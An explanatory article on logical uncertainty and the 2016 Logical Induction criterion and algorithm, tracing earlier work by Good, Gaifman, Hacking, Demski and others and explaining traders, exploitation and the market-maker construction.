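# Logical induction: how it was received, and whether language models made logical uncertainty moot

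## Uncertainty about mathematical facts, and attempts to measure it before 2016

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth already follows from known axioms or from a known program, so that thinking alone could resolve it. Examples include the value of a distant digit of pi and the truth of an unproved conjecture. Mathematicians often describe conjectures as probably true, but standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. At least one statistician had noticed this gap by 1950. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, made an ambitious attempt to close it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a criterion for rational belief about unproved claims and an algorithm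 that meets it. It remains in question whether that result solved the problem, and whether language models, which learn to state confidence in mathematical claims without any such theory, have made the problem moot.

### Not having looked, and not having thought

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that someone can have about a program's output, even when they know exactly which program is running. If the input depends on a coin toss they haven't seen, their uncertainty is empirical, and they can resolve it only by looking at the coin. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and they haven't done the calculation, their uncertainty is logical. They can resolve it by calculating, without observing anything new about the world.

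People have credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, about logical matters. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on a mathematics blog, gives the example of the 10^100th digit of pi. Nobody has the computing power to find it, and most people would give each of the ten possible digits a credence of about 1/10, even though the digit isn't random and no one has proved that the digits of pi are evenly spread. Similarly, before testing whether a large number N has any divisors, one could reasonably have a credence of about 1/ln(N) that it is prime, or roughly 0.4% for a hundred-digit number.

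These credences seem sensible, while being sure for no reason that the 10^100th digit is a 9 seems foolish. The difference is surprisingly hard to explain.

### Coherence and its price

For empirical matters there is a standard answer: credences should be coherent, that is, they should obey the laws of probability given the logical relations between the claims. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, put the laws in roughly this form:

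- A claim that is true on logical grounds alone gets credence 1, and a contradiction gets 0.
- If A implies B, then B gets at least as much credence as A.
- If A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the two credences.

The law about implication is redundant. If A implies B, then A and not-B cannot both be true, so their credences add up to at most 1. Since the credence in not-B is 1 minus the credence in B, the credence in A cannot exceed the credence in B.

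In the 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave a betting argument for obeying these laws. Suppose a ticket pays $1.00 if claim A is true and nothing otherwise. A reasoner with credence 0.60 in A regards $0.60 as a fair price and will buy or sell the ticket at that price. If she also has credence 0.30 in not-A, a bookie can buy both tickets from her for $0.90. Exactly one of them pays, so he collects $1.00 and she loses ten cents whether or not A is true. If her credences were 0.60 and 0.50, he could sell her both tickets for $1.10 and pay back $1.00, and she would again lose ten cents. He can guarantee a profit this way unless her two prices add up to exactly $1.00. A set of bets that loses money for the person who accepts it, whatever turns out to be true, is called a Dutch book, and the argument is that a rational person should not be willing to accept one.

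Applied to mathematics, these laws ask for far too much. Fix some axioms, for instance those of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and treat everything that follows from them as certain. Then consider the digit again:

1. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of pi is in fact a 7. Calculating it takes finitely many steps, so "the digit is a 7" is a theorem.
2. An implication is true whenever its conclusion is true. So "if 1+1=2, then the digit is a 7" is a theorem too, odd as it sounds.
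3. By the law about implication, a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1+1=2.
4. Her credence in 1+1=2 is 1. Her credence that the digit is a 7 must therefore be 1, before she has calculated anything.

If the digit is not a 7, the same steps give credence 1 to "not a 7" and credence 0 to "a 7". She may not answer 10% in either case. Since the argument works for any theorem, coherence requires logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one believes.

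The betting argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the digit is a 7, and the reasoner sells tickets for $0.10 that pay $1.00 if it is. A bookie who has calculated the digit buys one, and the reasoner loses $0.90 in every possible world, because the digit is 7 in all of them. The philosopher Ellery Eells complained in 1990 that a bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't to make a Dutch book against her.

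A perfectly coherent reasoner would have no uncertainty about the digit left to measure. Defending coherence as an ideal that real people fall short of therefore does not help much here, though it is a fair defence for coins and weather.

### From Good to Hacking and Savage

I. J. Good, a British statistician, had recognised the difficulty by 1950. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, he proposed a weaker form of coherence that a limited reasoner could satisfy, and he wanted a method that a machine could in principle carry out. His proposal made this a respectable problem about limited reasoners, but it did not supply such a method.

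In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman worked out precisely what full coherence means for credences in mathematical sentences. Axioms like Peano's leave some sentences undecided, neither provable nor refutable, and there are many ways to settle all of them without contradiction. Gaifman showed that any coherent set of credences is a weighted mixture of these complete, consistent assignments of truth values. A coherent reasoner can therefore be unsure only about undecided sentences. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes such a reasoner's credences as the final state of someone who could think forever. No program can compute them, because it would have to give 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence, and no program can separate the two for arithmetic. Gaifman had defined where reasoning should end up, but not what to believe along the way.

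Two papers from 1967 considered a person who has not yet reached a proof. The philosopher Ian Hacking looked for weaker versions of coherence and the Dutch book argument, so that a reasoner would have to respect an implication only once she had proved it. This removes the absurd demand about the digit of pi, but it offers no guidance for the time before the proof, which is the only time she is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues call Hacking's methods "ultimately unsatisfactory" but consider his approach close in spirit to their own.

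Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues also trace to him the idea that credences should follow frequencies. If a tenth of similar claims are true, and nothing else is known, the credence should be about a tenth. Savage left formal requirements but no procedure that met them.

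### Credences that improve as a program runs

Abram Demski, who later joined MIRI, gave an actual procedure in 2012. As Hahn describes it, the procedure draws a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely (the weight halves with each added symbol), and declares it true. It then keeps drawing, skipping any sentence that contradicts the earlier picks or already follows from them. The credence in a sentence is the probability that this process ends up labelling it true, which makes the credences coherent by construction.

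No computer can carry out the process exactly, because it cannot always determine whether a new sentence contradicts the old ones. But a program can approximate the process by searching for contradictions and discarding the sentences that cause them. The credences shift as the program runs, and in the limit they become coherent. This was a real advance on Gaifman's work, which gave no way for a machine to approximate its ideal reasoner.

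Coherence in the limit is too easy to achieve. A program given the number 7 cannot output both 0 and 1, yet a reasoner could give each output credence 1 for as long as the program runs, correct herself when the answer appears, and still count as coherent in the limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives an even cruder example, in which a reasoner starts by giving every sentence credence 0, works through all possible proofs in order, and raises each sentence to 1 once she finds its proof. In the limit she believes all the theorems and only the theorems, but she never has a useful opinion about anything unproved. A better reasoner would spot patterns well before finding the proofs.

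In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012, though later MIRI work usually dates it to 2013), Hutter, Ng and colleagues instead listed the properties one might want from probabilities on sentences and asked whether all of them could hold together. Two of these properties matter for later work.

One condition, which goes back to Gaifman, is that the credence in "every number has property F" should equal the limit of the credences in "0 has F", "0 and 1 have F", "0, 1 and 2 have F", and so on. A reasoner who satisfies this condition can learn a general law from its instances.

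The other wish is non-dogmatism, which means never giving credence 0 to something that might be true, because no evidence can raise a credence from 0. In its strongest form, non-dogmatism covers every sentence that holds in some possible interpretation, and this conflicts with Gaifman's condition. For example, "No proof from Peano's axioms ends in a contradiction" is a general claim that can be checked for each individual proof. Gaifman's condition therefore requires credence 1 in the claim and credence 0 in its negation. But Kurt Gödel proved that Peano's axioms, if consistent, cannot refute that negation, so strict non-dogmatism requires giving it a credence above 0.

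Hutter and colleagues found that a weaker form of non-dogmatism is compatible with Gaifman's condition, and they constructed probabilities that satisfy every requirement on their list, which did not include computability.

### What Sawin and Demski ruled out

Will Sawin, a mathematician then at Princeton, and Demski proved at a MIRI workshop in July 2013 that the omission was unavoidable. MIRI published the proof a year and a half later in *New report* (2014).

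The theorem concerns two levels of mathematical claim, which logicians call Π1 and Π2 sentences. A Π1 sentence, the simpler kind, is a claim that every number passes some test that a computer can finish. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. A Π2 sentence, one level up, is a claim that for every number there is another that stands in some checkable relation to it. An example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2.

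A program can get all the Π1 claims right in the limit by believing each one until a counterexample appears. No such policy exists for Π2 claims, because no finite amount of checking either confirms or refutes them. Sawin and Demski showed that if a program's credences converge to 1 on every true Π1 claim and satisfy some modest coherence properties, then there are short, true Π2 claims to which the program gives credences as close to 0 as one likes.

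In terms of the wishes, one cannot have all of these together:

- a program whose credences get closer and closer to the intended ones;
- a weak form of coherence in the limit;
- no extreme credence without a proof or a refutation;
- credence approaching 1 in every true general claim as its instances come in.

Hutter and colleagues had in effect given up computability. No computer could even approximate their probabilities, even with unlimited time, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to build a working system. MIRI's 2016 algorithm instead gives up the last goal, that endless successful checks of a general claim should lead to certainty. It may check Goldbach's conjecture for one number after another forever, find no exception, and never assign it probability 1. This seems easier to accept, because some doubt is appropriate under non-dogmatism when there is no proof.

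### Updating on what one has proved

In 2014 Paul Christiano combined Gaifman's picture with Hacking's tolerance for contradictions that a limited reasoner has not yet found. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for MIRI, cite him on the problem of approximating Gaifman's mixtures. On their account, a limited reasoner may treat any assignment of truth values as a possible world until she finds a contradiction in it. She can then be uncertain about which of these worlds is the actual one, even if only one of them is really possible. This leaves open how much weight each world should get at the start. Christiano and Demski each proposed an answer, but Soares and Fallenstein found neither fully satisfactory.

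Simply striking out worlds as proofs come in can also wrongly lower a reasoner's credence in a claim just because she has worked out some of its consequences. Suppose she has credence 1/2 in A and 1/2 in B, and sees no connection between them. She then proves that A implies B, which rules out "A and not B", a combination that had a quarter of her credence. A is true in only one of the remaining three quarters, so her credence in A falls to 1/3, while her credence in B rises to 2/3. If she then proves that A also implies C, another claim to which she gave 1/2 and which she thought unrelated, her credence in A falls to 1/5, and after one more such proof to 1/9. Her credence in A keeps falling even though nothing she has learned refutes it, and since every claim has endless consequences, the same could happen to any claim she chose to examine.

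*All Mathematicians are Trollable* calls such a reasoner *trollable*. Somebody who chooses which theorems to show her can push her credence as far as he likes in either direction. The general proof takes more care than this arithmetic suggests, but the mechanism is the same. Something similar can happen to real people. Learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, the theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size, may lower a person's belief in the axiom of choice, from which the theorem follows. One such adjustment may well be reasonable, but it is much less reasonable for a person's opinion to depend on who picks the theorems.

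### Why MIRI wanted a theory

For most of its history this was a problem about the foundations of statistics and the philosophy of science, but MIRI's interest in it had a practical aim. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an artificial agent is logically uncertain whenever it considers what a plan would lead to, what a piece of software would do, or what an observation implies. The agent may have a program's full text and still not know what the program will do, because it has not run it. The problem is hardest when the program is the agent itself, or a successor it is thinking of building, because an agent that could predict everything a cleverer successor would do would already be as clever.

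They also held that testing is not enough where mistakes could be catastrophic, and that designers need to know what problem a system is solving before they can say why it should be trusted to solve it. Knowing this may not require a theory of credences in arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that sentences of logic capture the kind of reasoning a realistic agent would do, and offered them as a starting point. At least within MIRI, no one disputed that the theory was still missing. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in the abstract announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), "No satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet exists."

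By early 2016 MIRI's researchers had two partial answers. In one, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues modified Demski's procedure so that its credences would reflect logical relations early. Suppose a fast program lists an endless series of triples of claims, and for each triple there is a proof that exactly one claim is true, though not necessarily a proof of which one. The sum of the procedure's credences in each triple approaches 1 as the series goes on, even if the proofs grow too long to wait for. As a result, its credences also approach 1 along any series of theorems that a fast program can list, even before the theorems are proved.

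The same procedure would not necessarily assign a 10% probability to each possible value of a far-off digit of pi. A different construction from the same year handled such frequencies, but *Inductive Coherence* says it was unclear how to reconcile the two. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gave a similar summary of a year's work, in which the researchers could get each property alone but found it difficult to get both at once.

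### What would count as solving it

Garrabrant and colleagues write that a major obstacle in this field is that nobody is sure what a satisfactory solution would look like. Part of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish three things people may want from a solution.

Researchers may want a standard for good credences that explains why 10% is a better answer than 90% for the probability that an unknown digit of pi has a given value, and how credences should change as proofs come in. Such a standard need not be practical. Soares and Fallenstein compare it to Claude Shannon's 1950 account of ideal chess, which involves searching the complete tree of possible games. Nobody can build that tree, but programmers can use the idea of searching it to understand what a practical chess program should approximate. Coherence was the old candidate, but it fails because a person who met it would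 have no uncertainty left about provable mathematical facts.

They may want a usable method that gives a decent credence for a mathematical claim in a tolerable amount of time. Such a method can exist without any general standard behind it. The rule of thumb for primes is an example, though it covers only one family of claims. Experienced mathematicians seem to have another method, which they could not write down.

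Or they may want an account of how to act on such credences. This includes Savage's question of when more thinking is worth the effort, and which claims deserve it. It also includes the question of what would happen if an agent chose differently. An agent that is a fixed program will take exactly one of the actions it is considering, so the question becomes what would follow if a known program had an output that it does not have. This is a counterpossible, a question about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. In ordinary logic anything follows from an impossibility, so every answer to such a question counts as correct. Mathematicians can nevertheless give more specific answers. If Fermat's last theorem were false, they say, there would be elliptic curves of a kind now known not to exist. An agent could have excellent credences about its own output and still not know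 how to give answers of this sort about its own choices.

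## The 2016 criterion and the algorithm that meets it

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for good credences and proved that a program can meet it. They kept Ramsey and de Finetti's idea that bad credences lose money, but changed which bookies count. A reasoner's credences may still be good if a bookie beats her once by calculating a digit of pi that she hasn't, but they are bad if a bookie has a fast method for taking her money again and again. The paper makes this precise through several definitions, which it presents as the parts of a stock market.

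### Claims as shares

Every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, like the tickets in the classical betting argument. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and she must buy or sell shares, or fractions of them, at that price. Her price for A on day n, written P_n(A), is her credence in A on that day. Formally, the reasoner is the infinite sequence of price lists P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on, which a program must be able to compute. "Logical Induction" calls this sequence a market.

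Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner filling in a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. The spreadsheet shows what she believes so far, not what she would conclude if she thought for longer. For example, most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to stop and count if the sum is much longer.

Proofs come from the deductive process, a program that produces a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws one. In the paper's standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The process could also be a community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to a database. Either way the process is slow, and the reasoner's job is to give high prices to provable claims long before their proofs appear and low prices to claims that the process will later refute.

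Judging bets on claims that are still open requires knowing what the shares might turn out to be worth. The paper defines a world as any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything on that day's list true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", so that A and not-A always have opposite truth values.

This is a much weaker requirement than consistency with the axioms. Until the process has produced enough theorems to show that the 87,653rd digit of pi can't be both a 7 and an 8, a world in which it is both remains plausible. A program can check the weaker requirement for any finite set of sentences, whereas no program can determine in general whether a set of sentences contradicts the axioms of arithmetic. Hacking and Christiano had already allowed for contradictions that a limited reasoner hasn't found, and the 2016 criterion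 does the same by valuing bets in plausible worlds.

### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a betting strategy. Each day it places an order to buy or sell certain shares, and the size of the order can depend on all the prices up to and including that day's. A trader can also sell shares it doesn't own, but it then owes $1 for each of those shares whose claim is true.

For example, one trader compares the price of A with the price of "not not A", which is true exactly when A is. If A costs $0.40 and "not not A" costs $0.55, the trader buys 0.15 of a share of A and sells 0.15 of a share of "not not A". It makes about two cents and keeps them in every plausible world, because the shares it bought and the shares it sold are worth the same amount.

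The criterion considers only efficient traders. A trader is efficient if a program can write down its order for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The reasoner has no such limit, and in the 2016 algorithm she uses far more computing time than any one trader. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this definition for convenience. A stricter one, such as at most about n² steps, would make the reasoner less capable but faster to run.

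A trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares, minus anything it owes. This total can differ between plausible worlds. In the paper's example, a trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at $0.90, sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at $0.05 and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at $0.98. The trader spends $3.60 and receives $1.13, so its cash falls by $2.47.

Once the deductive process has proved that 1+1=2, the four shares are worth $4.00 in every plausible world, and the trader owes nothing on the three shares. The trader is ahead by $0.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and by $1.53 if it is false. Before that proof, 1+1≠2 in some plausible worlds, and in the worst of them the trader was down $6.47.

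To define exploitation, Garrabrant and colleagues take all such valuations together, over all days:

{ W(T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n) : n is any day and W is any world plausible on day n }

Here T_1 is what the trader bought, sold and paid on day 1, T_2 is the same for day 2, and so on. W(…) is the dollar value of the total in world W. The trader exploits the market if this set of numbers has a lower bound but no upper bound, which means the trader never risks losing more than some fixed amount, while its possible gains are unlimited.

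Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at $0.50 forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process proves the claim on day 20. By day 19 the trader has spent $9.50, all of which it would lose in the plausible worlds where 1+1≠2. From day 20 no such worlds remain, and the trader's net worth rises by $0.50 a day without end. It never risked more than $9.50, so it exploits the market.

A trader can exploit a market even if no share it buys ever pays out. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B can be proved. A trader buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten shares of B at $0.30, for $5.00 in all. Once the process proves "A or B", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.00. If the trader can keep buying at those prices, its net worth has no upper limit. The definition therefore also covers sentences the process never decides,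 where a reasoner's credences should still be consistent with each other.

### The criterion and the classical Dutch book

With these definitions, the criterion itself is short:

A market P satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process D if no efficiently computable trader exploits P relative to D.

The criterion requires that no fast betting strategy can make unlimited money from the reasoner's prices while risking only a limited amount. Any series of credences that meets the criterion is a logical inductor. There are many logical inductors, and the 2016 algorithm produces one.

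The classical condition is much harder to satisfy because it rules out even a single certain loss of one cent, however clever the bookie has to be to arrange it. This was the basis of Eells's complaint. A single loss to a bookie who has calculated one digit of pi doesn't violate the new criterion. To exploit the reasoner, the bookie would need a fast strategy that kept picking out underpriced digits forever. If the digits of pi are as hard to predict as they seem, and the reasoner's prices stay near $0.10, no such strategy exists.

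Hacking and Eells had both called for a weaker Dutch book condition, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe theirs as one. It is weaker in that it limits the bookie's computing power and ignores any finite loss. But it is also more demanding, because a classical Dutch book has to win in every possible world, whereas a trader can exploit a market by making unlimited gains in only some of the plausible worlds, as long as its losses in the others are limited. For instance, a trader might buy one share of an undecidable claim at $0.50, another at $0.25, another at $0.125 and so on, never spending more than $1.00 in total. In the worlds where the claim is true, its wealth grows without limit, so it exploits the market even though no proof will ever show that it won.

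### A price that never settles

The paper connects the criterion, which is only about betting, to good reasoning by taking a possible defect in the reasoner's credences and describing an efficient trader that would exploit it. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, a logical inductor can't have that defect. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties this way, the simplest being that the reasoner's credence in each sentence converges to a limit.

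Suppose that her price for some claim A keeps moving between $0.40 and $0.50 forever. A trader that never holds more than one share buys at $0.40 and sells at $0.50:

| Price of A | Trade | Cash afterwards | Net worth if A is false | Net worth if A is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | buys one share | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | $0.60 |
| $0.50 | sells it | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| $0.40 | buys one share | −$0.30 | −$0.30 | $0.70 |
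| $0.50 | sells it | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| $0.40 | buys one share | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | $0.80 |
| $0.50 | sells it | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |

The trader gains at least $0.10 in each cycle and is never down by more than $0.40. After a thousand cycles it has made at least $100. It needs no information about whether A is true or what A means. This trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor's price cannot behave like this.

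The same argument works for any two prices, however close together. If a price never converged, it would fall below some number and rise above some higher number infinitely often, and a trader could profit from the gap. So a logical inductor's price for every claim must converge. The limit doesn't have to be 0 or 1, and we can't tell from this argument how long convergence will take.

This argument depends on the limit of one share. Without it, the trader might buy ten shares at $0.40 and sell them at $0.50, then do the same with a hundred shares, then a thousand, and so on. Every completed batch makes a profit. But when the trader has just spent $400 on the thousand shares, it has made only $11 from the earlier batches, so it is down $389 in the worlds where A is false. After buying the next batch, of ten thousand, it is down $3,889 in those worlds. Its possible losses have no limit, so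 it does not exploit the market.

Without this rule the criterion would be far too strict. A gambler who can borrow without limit and doubles his stake after every loss comes out ahead as soon as he wins once, even at fair odds. A strategy like this could make sensible credences look irrational.

### A sentence about its own price

The trader in the table breaks one rule in the paper, which requires orders to be continuous in the prices. A small enough change in a price must make only a small change in the order, but this trader buys a whole share at $0.40 and nothing at $0.41. In practice, the size of an order has to be a formula built from prices and fractions by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that can never divide by zero.

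The trader is easy to repair. It can start buying when the price falls below $0.425 and increase its order gradually, so that it holds a full share by the time the price reaches $0.40. It can sell just as gradually between $0.475 and $0.50. It then makes at least $0.05 on every share it buys and sells, which is still enough to exploit the market.

The rule exists because a reasoner with credences about all of arithmetic also has credences about herself. Arithmetic can describe programs, and a program computes her prices. A technique from Gödel makes it possible to write a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5".

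No price for this sentence is exactly right. If the price is below $0.50, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1.00. Otherwise, the sentence is false and the share is worth nothing. A trader could buy one share at any price below $0.50 and sell one share at any other price. It would gain $0.51 by buying at $0.49 and $0.50 by selling at $0.50.

A new sentence of this kind comes up every day. If the trader waited for each bet to be settled before making another, it would gain at least $0.50 each time and never risk much, whatever prices the reasoner chose. So if the definition of a trader allowed such sudden jumps, no reasoner with credences about her own prices could meet the criterion.

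A continuous trader can't switch so suddenly. Suppose its order is 100 × (0.5 − price) shares, where a negative number means selling. It buys one share at $0.49, buys half a share at $0.495, and sells one share at $0.51. At exactly $0.50 it does nothing, so the reasoner can safely set that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the rule as saying that traders can see prices only to a finite precision. The classical argument did not need this restriction on the bookies, but some such restriction seems unavoidable if the reasoner is to have accurate beliefs about her own beliefs.

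When there is only one claim, an order that changes continuously from buying to selling must be zero at some price in between. With several claims it is harder to find safe prices, because a trader's order for one claim can depend on the prices of the others. The paper uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which says that if a continuous rule sends every point of a solid cube to a point of the same cube, then it leaves at least one point where it was. This is true in any number of dimensions, and a list of prices for k claims is a point in a k-dimensional cube. The rule that Garrabrant and colleagues apply to each claim is:

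new price = old price + number of shares the trader orders at the old prices

If the result is above 1 the rule changes it to 1, and if it is below 0 the rule changes it to 0. It makes no economic sense to add a number of shares to a price, and the paper admits that the rule is odd. But consider a list of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. There are three possibilities for each claim:

- The trader orders nothing, so it can't gain.
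- The trader buys. Since buying would push the price up, the price can stay the same only if it is already $1.00, and no share is ever worth more than that.
- The trader sells. The price must then already be $0.00, so the trader receives nothing and may end up owing $1.00 a share.

At these prices the trader cannot make money on that day's trades in any world. The only such price is $0.50 for the trader that orders 100 × (0.5 − price) shares, and $1.00 for one that buys a single share at any price. Defensive forecasting, an earlier statistical method, also chooses forecasts that a known continuous betting strategy can't beat.

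### Building the algorithm

A fixed point protects the reasoner from one trader whose strategy she knows, but the criterion requires protection from every efficient trader, and there are infinitely many. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm combines them into a single trader and sets prices that this trader cannot exploit. The paper calls the algorithm's three parts Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

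The budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and ensures the trader never loses more than b dollars in any plausible world. Before passing on an order, it checks how the trader stands in each plausible world and how much the new order could lose there. Suppose the budget is $3, the trader is already down $2 in some world, and today's order would lose another $4 there. The trader can lose only $1 more, so the budgeter reduces the whole order to a quarter of its size, or further if another world requires it. If the trader's original orders would already have used up the budget on an earlier day, in a world that was plausible then, the budgeter cancels all the trader's later orders.

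The budgeter does not affect a trader that would never have lost as much as b dollars. Any trader that exploits the market has some limit to its losses, so it still exploits the market when its budget b is larger than that limit.

The trading firm needs a list of all efficient traders, but no program can determine in general whether another program always finishes within a polynomial number of steps. So the firm pairs every program with every polynomial, runs the program for only as many steps as the polynomial allows, and places no order if the program has not produced a valid one by then. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and nothing else.

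The amount each of these traders will need to risk isn't known in advance, so the firm includes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3, and so on. It multiplies the orders from the copy of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b), then adds the weighted orders together. The copy of trader 3 with a budget of $2, for instance, has a weight of 2^(−5), or 1/32.

These weights shrink quickly enough to limit the firm's total losses. Even if every copy of every trader lost its whole budget, the firm would lose only $2. (The sum of b × 2^(−b) over all budgets is 2, and the sum of 2^(−k) over all traders is 1.)

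The firm also has to calculate its order in finite time, so it lets trader k start only on day k, which keeps the number of active traders finite on any day. Missing the earlier days changes a trader's net worth by at most a fixed amount, so it doesn't affect whether the trader exploits the market. Each trader still has infinitely many copies, one for each budget, but the copies whose budgets are larger than anything the trader could have lost so far all place the same order, so the firm can add up their weights in one step.

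The market maker sets the prices. Each day it receives the firm's strategy, which is a formula for what the firm would order at any prices. It then tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the firm can't gain more than 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. It allows this small gain because the prices that would rule out any gain, called a fixed point, may be irrational numbers that the program can't write down exactly. The search always ends, because the firm's order changes continuously with the prices, so any fractions close enough to the fixed point will do. Checking each list also takes finite time, because only the claims in the firm's order matter, and they can be true or false in only finitely many combinations.

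On each day of the algorithm, the firm works out its strategy from the earlier prices, and the market maker chooses that day's prices in response. Those prices are the reasoner's credences.

### Why no efficient trader can win

The proof that the algorithm meets the criterion now takes two steps:

1. If any efficient trader exploited the prices, so would the firm. Suppose trader 3 could do it with a budget of $2. The firm's net worth is always at least 1/32 of this trader's net worth, minus the $2 that all the other copies can lose between them. If the trader's net worth reached $6,400 in some plausible world, the firm would have at least $198 there. So if there were no limit to the trader's gains, there would be no limit to the firm's gains either, while the firm's losses would still be limited to $2.
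2. The firm does not exploit the prices. It gains at most $1/2 on the first day, $1/4 on the second, $1/8 on the third and so on, which adds up to less than $1 however long it trades.

Therefore no efficient trader exploits the prices, and the algorithm produces a logical inductor. The argument works for any deductive process, so the same program can assign probabilities to statements in arithmetic or set theory, depending on which theorems it receives.

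Individual traders can still make money, but the proof limits how much. The firm is never ahead by as much as $1, and the other copies can lose at most $2, so 1/32 of what trader 3 gains with its $2 budget must be less than $3. That trader can never be ahead by more than $96. For trader 100 with a $1 budget, the same calculation gives a limit of about $7.6 × 10^30. Both limits are finite, so the criterion treats the two cases alike. A reasoner might therefore miss a pattern for an extremely long time if the only traders that exploit it come late in the list, and the order of the list is largely up to the programmer.

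The algorithm learns mathematics even though its market maker uses no proofs and limits its losses equally in all worlds, including impossible ones. The deductive process influences the prices only through the budgeter, although traders can also search for proofs themselves.

New proofs rule out worlds, which changes how much each trader can risk. A trader that has sold many claims that are later proved uses up its budget and stops affecting prices. A trader that bought those claims early can place larger orders. If it then tries to buy similar unproved claims, the market maker has to raise their prices to keep the firm from profiting.

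This explains in general terms how credences improve, but not why a given proof should change a given credence by a specific amount. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the shorter 2017 version of *Logical Induction*, acknowledges that the updating mechanism is "not very transparent" and leaves room for a more principled account of it.

### Traders and Solomonoff's experts

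The algorithm draws heavily on the work of Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described an ideal method for predicting a sequence of observations, such as a string of 0s and 1s. The method uses every computable hypothesis about how the sequence might continue, and initially gives more weight to simpler ones. After each observation, it applies Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the hypotheses that predicted that observation well. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

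Garrabrant and colleagues regard their algorithm as a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty. Like Solomonoff induction, it combines an infinite list of experts with shrinking weights and starts with no knowledge of its subject. The deductive process supplies only facts such as that sentence 92,305 is true and sentence 8,517 is false, without any explanation of what the sentences mean.

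A program can carry out logical induction but not Solomonoff's method, though this difference may matter less than it seems. Solomonoff's method also becomes computable if one limits the running time of its hypotheses, much as the 2016 criterion limits the running time of traders.

The more important difference is that every expert in Solomonoff's method must predict the observations, while a trader doesn't have to predict anything. If the reasoner's prices for A and not-A don't add up to $1.00, a trader can profit from the same pair of bets as the classical bookie, without predicting whether A is true. It can make the same trade whether A is about prime numbers or the output of a program.

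In Solomonoff's method, an expert that knew only that A and not-A have opposite truth values could not take part, because it would have no prediction to offer. In the market, a trader with only that knowledge can correct the prices of A and not-A when they don't add up to 1, and leave everything else to other traders. The prices can therefore become consistent with many logical relations, even if each trader keeps track of only one.

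Traders can do this only because they see the combined prices, which their own orders help determine. Solomonoff's experts predict without seeing the average, so his method has no such circularity and does not need the continuity rule.

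## What the 2016 result guarantees and what it leaves unsolved

Garrabrant and colleagues sort the properties that follow from their criterion into twelve groups. Some properties concern the limit, which is the credence the reasoner approaches in a single claim if she keeps thinking forever, but they don't determine her credence on any particular day. Others concern an endless list of claims that a fast program can write out, one for each day. For these, the reasoner must have a good credence in the nth claim by day n, which may be long before anyone could prove or refute it.

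The paper calls this assigning credences "in a timely manner". Let A_1, A_2, ... be the claims and p_1, p_2, ... the credences they ought to get. The reasoner assigns them in a timely manner if, for every margin of error, there is some day N after which P_n(A_n), her credence in A_n on day n, always lies within that margin of p_n. She may be wrong about every claim up to the Nth, and the definition puts no limit on how large N can be.

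### Where the credences end up

In the limit, a logical inductor's credences are coherent. The price of every theorem approaches $1.00. If "1+1=2" stayed at $0.50 after it was proved, for example, a trader could keep buying underpriced shares. Similar traders push the price of every refuted claim towards zero, and make the prices of two incompatible claims, A and B, add up in the limit to the price of "A or B". Demski's 2012 procedure already had this kind of coherence, so coherence in the limit is not the main appeal of the 2016 result.

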